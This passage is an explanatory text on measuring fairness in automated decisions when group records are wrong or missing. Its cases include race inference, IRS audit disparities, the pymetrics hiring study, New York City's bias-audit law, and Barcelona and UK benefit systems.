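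Wrong group records also undermine attempts to make a model fairer. Wu and colleagues flipped up to half of the group labels in the Adult training data and then applied a recent method for equalising AUC between groups. The more labels they flipped, the further the groups' true AUCs were from the overall figure. Their alternative method requires the model to be fair for every set of true groups within a chosen distance of the recorded ones. An organisation using it must therefore estimate how wrong its records are, and the fairness guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

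### Inferring race from names and addresses

Some organisations have no group records to correct. US lenders generally may not require applicants for car loans or credit cards to state their race, yet they must not discriminate by race. Regulators have therefore inferred it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods using Bayes' rule:

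P(Black | surname, area) = P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black) × P(Black) / [the same product for Black people + the same product for everyone else]

Suppose a fifth of the population is Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen person is Black are 1 to 4. The person's surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, which changes the odds to 3 to 4. Black people are also four times as likely as others to live in the person's neighbourhood, which changes the odds to 12 to 4, or a probability of 75%. Multiplying the odds by both ratios assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

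An analyst still has to turn probabilities, such as a 75% chance that someone is Black, into a selection rate. The simplest way is to set a threshold, count everyone above it as Black, and leave out people whose race is uncertain. The US consumer finance regulator's work with inferred race supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, but critics found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

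In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assumes everyone belongs to their neighbourhood's larger group gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points, because the 30 disadvantaged people with loans are counted as advantaged and the 30 advantaged people without loans are counted as disadvantaged.

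In the second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood it approves 80% of them, compared with 70% of the advantaged group, and in the poor one it approves 30%, compared with 20%. The advantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, because most of the disadvantaged group live in the poor neighbourhood. The analyst's method gives a gap of 46 points.

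Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead, so someone with a 75% chance of being Black counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a non-Black one. This gives the correct 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second. The weighted estimate is right if applicants with the same name and address details have the same average outcome whatever their race. It is too low if a lender favours white applicants over their Black neighbours, so it tends to miss part of the disparity where direct discrimination is most likely.

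When the researchers tested the methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded applicants' race, the threshold method overstated the disparities and the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. Those who remained in the Black group lived mostly in heavily Black areas, where approval rates for Black applicants were lower than elsewhere. The public data had no surnames, so the test inferred race from location alone. The errors may be larger or smaller when names are available.

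Another approach estimates how many people in a set belong to a group, without deciding which ones. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses this approach, which researchers call *quantification*. Suppose a program guesses people's sex, and labels 80% of women and 10% of men as women. If it labels 31% of the chain's promoted assistants as women, the true share is 30%, since 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.31. If the same calculation gives 50% for an equal number of assistants who were not promoted, the chain promoted 37.5% of the women and 58% of the men. The result depends on the program having the same error rates for promoted and unpromoted staff, unlike the clerk in the earlier example, whose error rates differed between the two.

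### Reporting a range instead of one figure

An auditor who can't justify a single estimate can report the range of values consistent with the data. With the recorded rates of 56.4% and 45.6%, the auditor might know that a fifth of each recorded group is misclassified but not which people. If the misclassified people in A were all rejected and those in B were all selected, the true rates would be 76.4% for A and 25.6% for B. In the opposite case, they would be 36.4% and 65.6%. The records alone therefore don't establish which group had the higher rate, and the 18-point gap follows only if the errors are unrelated to selection.

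*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calculates such ranges when the necessary facts are in separate data sets. A bank might know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census records occupation and ethnicity, but neither source links savings to ethnicity. The method goes through the combinations of all three that are consistent with both sources, calculates the fairness measure for each, and reports the lowest and highest results.

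In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true value. But for the difference in selection rates, it was on average 57 percentage points wide, which is often too wide to be useful. Ramineni and colleagues also suggest averaging all the possible values to get a single estimate. For the impact ratio, the average error in this estimate was only 0.01, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But the errors had a standard deviation of 0.41, so an organisation that calculated a ratio of 0.8 could easily have a true ratio of 0.4 or 1.2.

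A wide range can still be conclusive if all of it falls on one side of a threshold. In a test on the Adult dataset, every possible impact ratio between women and men was below 0.8. The researchers had reduced the data to three yes-or-no variables, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially as more are added.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits to estimate how often the IRS audited Black taxpayers. The researchers, who included IRS and Treasury staff, calculated bounds that allowed for every possible relationship between race and audits. These bounds could not show whether the IRS audited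 Black taxpayers more or less often than others, so the researchers added assumptions that they could test.

They first estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They then calculated the disparity in two ways. The first was the weighted estimate. For the second, they fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then subtracted the line's value at a probability of 0 from its value at 1.

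Each estimate can be wrong where the other is right. In the example of misrecorded groups, the probability of belonging to A is 0.8 for people recorded in A and 0.2 for people recorded in B. The weighted method gives a gap of only 6.5 points, while the straight line gives the true gap of 10.8 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 18 points. In the example where a lender approves only the rich neighbourhood, the weighted method gives the true gap, while the straight line gives 250 points, which is impossible because a gap cannot exceed 100 points.

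Let D be the true difference in audit rates, Y whether the IRS audits a taxpayer, B whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the estimated probability of being Black. With enough data,

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. The true disparity lies between the two estimates when both covariances are positive, but may lie outside them when the covariances have opposite signs. For the lender that favours the disadvantaged group, the estimates are about 18 and 115 points, while the true disparity is 10.

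Elzayn and colleagues checked the signs of the two covariances by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both were positive, and results were similar using voter records from six other states. The racial categories didn't match perfectly across sources, so the researchers followed those in the name files and counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black.

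The weighted method estimated that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line method estimated a gap of 1.34 points. These estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. The researchers found similar disparities in other years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the disparity was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others, so the disparity didn't arise only because Black taxpayers claimed the credit more often. The amount of tax they underreported didn't explain it either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

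To find the cause, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found in returns that the IRS had not selected. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoid the selective labels problem. They then simulated different ways of selecting the same share of returns for audit from the credit claimants in this sample. The table gives audit rates calculated with the weighted method.

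| Returns selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The choice of label reverses the disparity. Claimants with the most underreported tax often conceal business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often make errors about which children they may claim, and these errors lead to overclaimed credits. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but according to public documents, its main programme for these audits looks for people who are ineligible for credits. The IRS's actual audit rates also resemble those in the last row.

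The label doesn't account for the whole disparity. Perfect detection of overclaimed credits would produce a gap in audit rates of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96. Less complete records for Black families may be part of the reason. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, and the father was missing from the records of 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9% for other taxpayers. An unmarried father's valid claim is harder to confirm if his name is missing, and the gap in audit rates was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependants. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers could not publish tests of the details of the IRS model.

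Changing the label would make audits more expensive. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional underreporting found would exceed the added cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants at first.

In a letter to Congress that September, Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, said that the agency's internal work had validated the general findings. He said the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of several credits, had changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting cases. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2025) reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the number of these audits did fall,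 but that the IRS had not yet defined its process for reducing the racial disparity and had no results from its efforts. The IRS has since lost many staff, and it opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the year before, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Auditing fewer people doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

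The outcomes of past audits may also mislead the IRS. If a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the agency generally disallows the claim, whether or not it was valid. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* warns that because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could select returns that resemble those of people who didn't reply rather than those of people who broke the rules.

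### The privacy objection

Organisations could avoid much of this estimation by asking people for their race, origin or disability, but people have good reasons to refuse. Someone can later use the data to discriminate, as the Dutch tax office's benefits department did with nationality data. Managers or governments may also break a promise to use sensitive data only for fairness tests. People who distrust the promise may leave the question blank or give a false answer, so requiring an answer may not produce accurate data.

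Defenders of collecting race data reply that leaving race unrecorded doesn't prevent unequal treatment and, as the tax audits show, makes it harder to discover. Inferring race is also intrusive, since it assigns people a race that they never disclosed and that may be wrong.

Organisations can also limit who sees the data and for what purpose. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the names and matched the voter records in a closed environment, left out political party, and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman in May 2023 that the IRS had used the estimated probabilities only to analyse past audits and would not use them to choose whom to audit. US lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race, provided the lenders use the answers only to check compliance.

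The reply is a convincing case for measuring disparities, but it doesn't justify adding everyone's race to their personnel file, because a sample is often enough. If groups A and B are equal in size, a random sample of 2,000 people would estimate the 18-point gap to within about 4 points, 19 times out of 20. For a group that makes up 5% of staff, the same sample would include only about 100 members, and the margin would be about 10 points. These margins assume everyone answers truthfully. If the people an organisation has treated worst are the least willing to answer, even a well-designed sample will understate the gap.

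## What bias audits of deployed systems have found

Once the retail chain has reliable group data for at least a sample of its staff, it can run a bias audit of its promotion model, which is a structured test of whether the model's decisions or errors differ between groups. Each step of the audit also depends on other records that the chain may never have thought to keep.

### The steps of an audit

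The auditor first has to decide which stages of the promotion process to audit. The chain's model scores candidates, store managers choose whom to put forward, and head office chooses whom to promote. An audit of the scores alone misses any disparity that arises at the other two stages. To cover all three, the auditor needs a record of every candidate at every stage, including those who dropped out.

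The auditor then needs access to at least the decisions the system actually made, and the model version and threshold in use at the time. The chain's own analysts can see everything but have an interest in the result, and a vendor may refuse to show outsiders how its model works. If the chain doesn't keep the original data, nobody can repeat the audit later, as happened in Amsterdam.

Audits of hiring tools mostly report only selection rates and impact ratios, because employers have no performance records for the people they rejected. Such audits can show that groups fared differently, but not that the tool made more mistakes about one group than another.

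A significance test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ people have selection rates s₁ and s₂, and p is the rate for both groups combined, the usual test calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If the true rates are equal, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty. Suppose the model selects 50% of men and 38% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.76. With 100 people in each group, z is about 1.7, so chance remains a plausible explanation. With 1,000 in each group, z is about 5.4, and chance is no longer plausible. The test assumes that each row is a different person. If a fault in the personnel system had recorded every candidate ten times, the auditor would get 5.4 from only 100 men and 100 women.

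The auditor also breaks the results down by job, store or year, which only works if the chain uses the same job codes everywhere. If northern stores call a job "team leader" and southern stores call it "supervisor", a job-by-job audit splits it into two groups, and each may be too small to test.

The last step, which few audits reach, is to find the cause. The most direct way to test whether inconsistent records are responsible is to correct them and run the model again. The chain could take the arrival times from its time clocks, apply one definition of lateness to all forty stores, and score the same candidates a second time. It couldn't do this if the stores had kept only the count of late arrivals. If the impact ratio for women rose from 0.64 to 0.74, the two definitions would account for part of the gap. If the inconsistency were in the labels, the chain would also have to retrain the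 model.

### Games that screened four million applications

Outsiders seldom see the decisions of a commercial hiring tool. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could have confidential company information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

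Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The positive label was therefore a proxy for job performance, since it recorded only that the employer had picked a current employee as an example, who may or may not have been good at the job. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. It rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and with about 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the rejected ones.

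This method rewards resemblance to the existing staff, so it carries the risk that Goodman described in Amazon's recruiting tool. If most of an employer's staff are white, and white and Black people play some of the games differently for reasons unrelated to the job, a model can learn the difference without any information about race. Pymetrics knew of the problem and tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Researchers whose work the company funded inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

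In the pooled results, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio among these groups was 0.90, which looked acceptable under the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no ratios below that threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

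| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough race data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Same, without the correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those 82 or 47 positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if these positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

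Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions and 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. When the researchers defined groups by race and sex together, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Combining race and sex increases measured adverse impact partly because the highest selection rate among many small groups tends to exceed the highest among a few large ones, which makes the four-fifths rule harder to satisfy.

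Nearly 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so 974 of the 1,746 positions went untested for Black applicants. They expect complete data to reveal more affected positions and people. The totals would very likely rise, but the 10.6% figure could rise or fall, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that refused.

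The study did not trace the disparities to data. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and could not see how pymetrics had developed the models. The disparities could have come from an employer's choice of example staff, games that measure some groups less accurately, or differences between the applicants and the people in the training data. The vendor's records contained inconsistencies, such as duplicate applications and an organisation number that several employers shared by mistake. The researchers fixed these before the analysis and report that doing so had minimal effects on the data.

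The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for other positions for the next 330 days, so a recording error or one unrepresentative session could count against someone at several employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Poor sessions are only one possible reason for the repeated rejections, because some people may have suited none of the jobs they applied for.

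### How pooling hides a disparity

Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, explained the difference between the pooled and separate results to Dunham (2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). She described a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity even when a tool disadvantages the same group in every job. Suppose a vendor's tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, for two jobs. One is warehouse work, which is easier to get, and most of group B applies for it.

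| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.98 |

The tool recommends members of Group B at a much lower rate for both jobs, yet the pooled ratio is almost perfect because they prefer the job with more openings.

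Pooled figures alone can also lead an auditor to suspect a tool that treats both groups identically. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 50% of finance applicants from each group, but 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply to the warehouse and 800 of group B's 1,000 apply to finance. The pooled rates are then 74% for group A and 56% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.76.

US guidelines call for assessing each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors of hiring algorithms should do the same. However, separate analysis produces small groups, in which even a large gap may not be statistically significant. An auditor can reduce this problem by calculating the gap within each job and then averaging the gaps, instead of merging the applicants. In the table, group B trails by 20 points in the warehouse and 15 in finance, so any weighted average of the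 two gaps lies between 15 and 20 points, while merging the applicants gives a gap of 1 point.

### New York City's bias audit law

Pooling matters in practice because New York City's Local Law 144 permits it in bias audits. The law bans employers from using an automated tool to help make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

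*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) sets out the few things the audits must contain. If a tool selects people, the auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool gives scores, the auditor must report the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations left out because their sex or race was unknown, and may omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The requirements do not cover age or disability. They also set no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool.

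Using the median can hide the effect of noisy records. In the earlier appraisal example, where part-timers had the noisier records, half of each group scored above the median of 600, which would give an impact ratio of 1.00 under the New York rules. With the promotion bar at 660, the ratio was 0.41.

Few employers have published a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from about 5% of them. This figure is hard to interpret because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under the law. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have concluded that it doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for roughly 2% of Fortune 500 companies, after a search that took hundreds of hours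 because the city keeps no central list. Only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023 were followed by one for 2024, although the law requires an audit every year.

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This figure is sometimes misquoted as the share of audits that passed. Gerchick and colleagues, who analysed 116 audits from 44 reports, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues' 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each, and if every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would include at least one. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, all the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

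Missing records make the published ratios hard to rely on. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If a tool selected a known members of the group out of n, and x people have no recorded group, then

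a / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.83, and 50 more applicants have no recorded race. If all 50 were Black, the ratio would be 0.56 if the tool rejected them all and 1.11 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8 if every applicant with missing data belonged to the group being assessed. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

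Some of the audits had little connection with the employers that published them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Several large companies' reports on HireVue tools contained results so similar that Gerchick and colleagues think they came from the same analyses. Another 16% of reports used test data rather than records of real decisions, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which will make the results look fair to every group whatever the real tool does.

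The city's example calculation appears to merge all of a vendor's data, according to Bommasani and colleagues. If so, an audit of pymetrics that followed it would have reported the ratio of 0.90 and missed the 82 positions. Even a careful audit under the law could not trace a disparity to its cause, because the law requires no information about training data, labels or the accuracy of applicants' records.

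Enforcement was weak for the first two and a half years. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

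The city has since taken a tougher line on AI generally. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner in early 2026, plans to rely on enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it won't make the audits more informative unless the rules on their content also change.

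### An employment agency without search records

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, covered much more than New York's law requires. The agency matches job seekers with employers' vacancies. An analyst reads each vacancy, chooses search terms and filters, and runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then reviews the returned profiles and sends a shortlist to the employer. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

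Overall, women and men were hired at similar rates. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even between women and men.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
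| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The gaps in mid-salary, high-salary and full-time vacancies are too large to be chance, but each ratio pools thousands of vacancies in different fields. Women could have a lower shortlisting rate even if every analyst treated women and men alike, because the agency may have matched women more often with vacancies that attracted many candidates. A comparison within sectors gives this explanation some support. Between the matching stage and the shortlist, women's share of candidates fell significantly in four of the twenty sectors, most sharply in real estate and architecture, where it dropped from 27.0% to 14.6%. It rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in the other fifteen. The records did not include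 candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not check whether the women and men matched with a vacancy were equally suited to it.

Women's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points below men's in 2017 and 1.3 points below in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would by itself have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so the relative gap seems to have narrowed too, but the audit could not establish why.

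Incomplete records weakened most of these results. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of more than 240,000 records each for women and men, because removing 24% of 497,000 would leave only about 378,000. The salary comparison probably leaves out many records too, since men's shortlisting rate was below 9.5% in all three salary bands but 11.9% overall. The near-parity in hiring is also uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

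The audit did not trace the disparities to data or any other cause. They could have come from the mix of candidates, the platform's filtering or the analysts' choices, and Galdón-Clavell states that the available records are not enough to separate the three. The agency kept no record of the search terms or filters that analysts used for any vacancy. If one analyst searched for "salesman" and another for "sales staff", candidates with the same experience could have appeared in one search but not the other. Such inconsistency could disadvantage women, but no one can now find out whether it happened. The vendor also did not disclose how its platform matched and ranked profiles.

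The hardest problem is the absence of people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but effectively none of the data at any stage. Even a 1% share would have been about 5,000 records. Galdón-Clavell suggests three possible explanations. Older people may not have registered with the service. Analysts or employers may have excluded them, which the platform made easy by offering age as a search filter. Or someone may have removed their records, for example through a rule that treated high ages as errors.

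The pattern fits the last explanation best. Analysts worked on separate vacancies without a shared protocol, so at least one of them would probably have let through more than a handful of older candidates in five years. A single rule in the software that exported or cleaned the data could easily remove everyone above a certain age. But a default age filter on the platform would produce the same result, and that would be a serious case of exclusion. The absence of older people among registered candidates doesn't settle the matter, because each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy and the data could omit people who registered but whom no analyst matched.

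With the right records, the agency could probably have answered the question in an afternoon. A list of everyone who registered, with dates of birth, would show whether older people used the service. The code that produced the data set would show whether it dropped them, and a log of search filters would show whether analysts had filtered them out. Without these records, an auditor can't tell whether the system discriminated against older people, who make up a seventh of the workforce, or whether someone made a spreadsheet error.

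### Fairness tests of British benefit models

Incomplete group records have also limited what a much larger public agency, the UK Department for Work and Pensions, can learn about its own system. The department uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments to people waiting for their first benefit. The model was trained on past fraud referrals and claimant data, so its labels may reflect whom staff chose to refer as well as who committed fraud. This selective labels problem also affected Rotterdam's welfare model.

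The department analysed this model for fairness in February 2024 and later released the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. The department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not yet analysed race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy.

The department nevertheless judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision on each claim. This should prevent the model from refusing anyone a payment by itself, but people it wrongly flags may still face extra checks and a delay while they have little money. The disparity alone is not enough to identify its cause, which could be uneven records, a biased choice of past referrals or real differences in fraud between groups.

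The analyses are missing because the department had limited ability to test for unfair effects. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported this problem in 2023 and attributed it partly to claimants not always answering the optional questions about their background.

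## When unequal data quality amounts to discrimination

The Department for Work and Pensions kept using its fraud model despite the disparity it had found. Anyone who calls such a decision discrimination needs an argument that leads from the state of the records to that word. Where records are at fault, the argument has four premises:

1. An organisation's records describe one group worse than another.
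2. The organisation's AI system therefore treats that group worse.
3. The organisation could have known this and done better at reasonable cost.
4. Causing such a disadvantage without adequate justification is discrimination.

The conclusion is that the organisation discriminates against the group. This does not strictly follow, because premise 3 concerns cost and premise 4 concerns justification. The argument also needs the assumption that an organisation has no adequate justification for causing harm it could have avoided at reasonable cost. That assumption seems right for most employers and lenders, though a public agency might argue that it has a legal duty to use the records it has.

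### Two assistants and their files

Suppose Carol and Denise have each worked for the retail chain for six years, and both have a true quality of 680 on the appraisal scale used earlier, where staff average 600. Promotion requires a score of 660. Carol's manager wrote an appraisal every year, while Denise's manager wrote only one in six years. Every appraisal gives the correct figure of 680, but the chain's model gives less weight to one appraisal than to six. If the error in a single appraisal has a standard deviation of 55, the formula for noisy signals gives Carol an estimate of 667 and Denise 636, so the chain promotes Carol but not Denise.

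Denise lost a promotion for a reason unconnected with her work, even though nobody wrote anything false about her and the model correctly weighed the evidence it had. If her manager neglected everybody's files, and his staff were as diverse as any other manager's, most people would say the chain had been careless with her but had not discriminated against her.

Now suppose the chain requires appraisals only for full-timers and lets each manager decide whether to appraise part-timers. Suppose also that Denise works part-time and that most part-timers are women. Her file, estimate and lost promotion are the same as before. The only difference is that many other women have lost promotions in the same way.

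### Whether worse records cause worse treatment

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and it holds for minority applicants' credit files and for the records of patients who struggle to afford care. But "worse" is ambiguous, because poorer families in Allegheny County were disadvantaged by having fuller records.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. If the chain's cutoff were 580 instead of 660, thin files would raise the part-timers' pass rate. Even where a group fares worse, the records may not be the reason, and researchers have argued for years about how much of the disparity is due to data.

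The argument became public in June 2020, after a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun answered that he had not done so and meant only this program. He was probably right about the program, but that one case could hardly settle Gebru's wider complaint that talk of data leaves out the people who decide what to build and whom to use it on.

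Sara Hooker, then also at Google, argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that model design contributes to bias too. Developers often shrink a finished neural network by deleting its least important connections, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but the new errors fall disproportionately on kinds of example that were rare in the training data, which may include those from a minority group. Adding noise during training to protect privacy can have the same effect. In these cases the design amplifies an imbalance already in the data, so the data still contribute to the bias. Hooker argued that organisations will never perfect their data, partly because they often don't know who belongs to which group, but that they can at least choose designs that don't make the bias worse.

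*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) focuses more on the institution's choice of what to predict, such as using sales or length of service as a proxy for being a "good employee". That choice can change which group fares worse even when the records are perfect, as it did in the simulated tax audits.

Denise's case suggests that it is a mistake to look for a single culprit. If the chain had written six appraisals for her, she would have scored 667 and passed. If its developers had ignored the number of appraisals in a file, both women would have scored about 647 and failed, assuming half the staff had six appraisals and half had one. If management had set the pass mark at 630, both would have passed. Any one of these changes, to the data, the model or the institution's objective, would have given the two women the same result, so each of the original choices was a cause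 of the difference.

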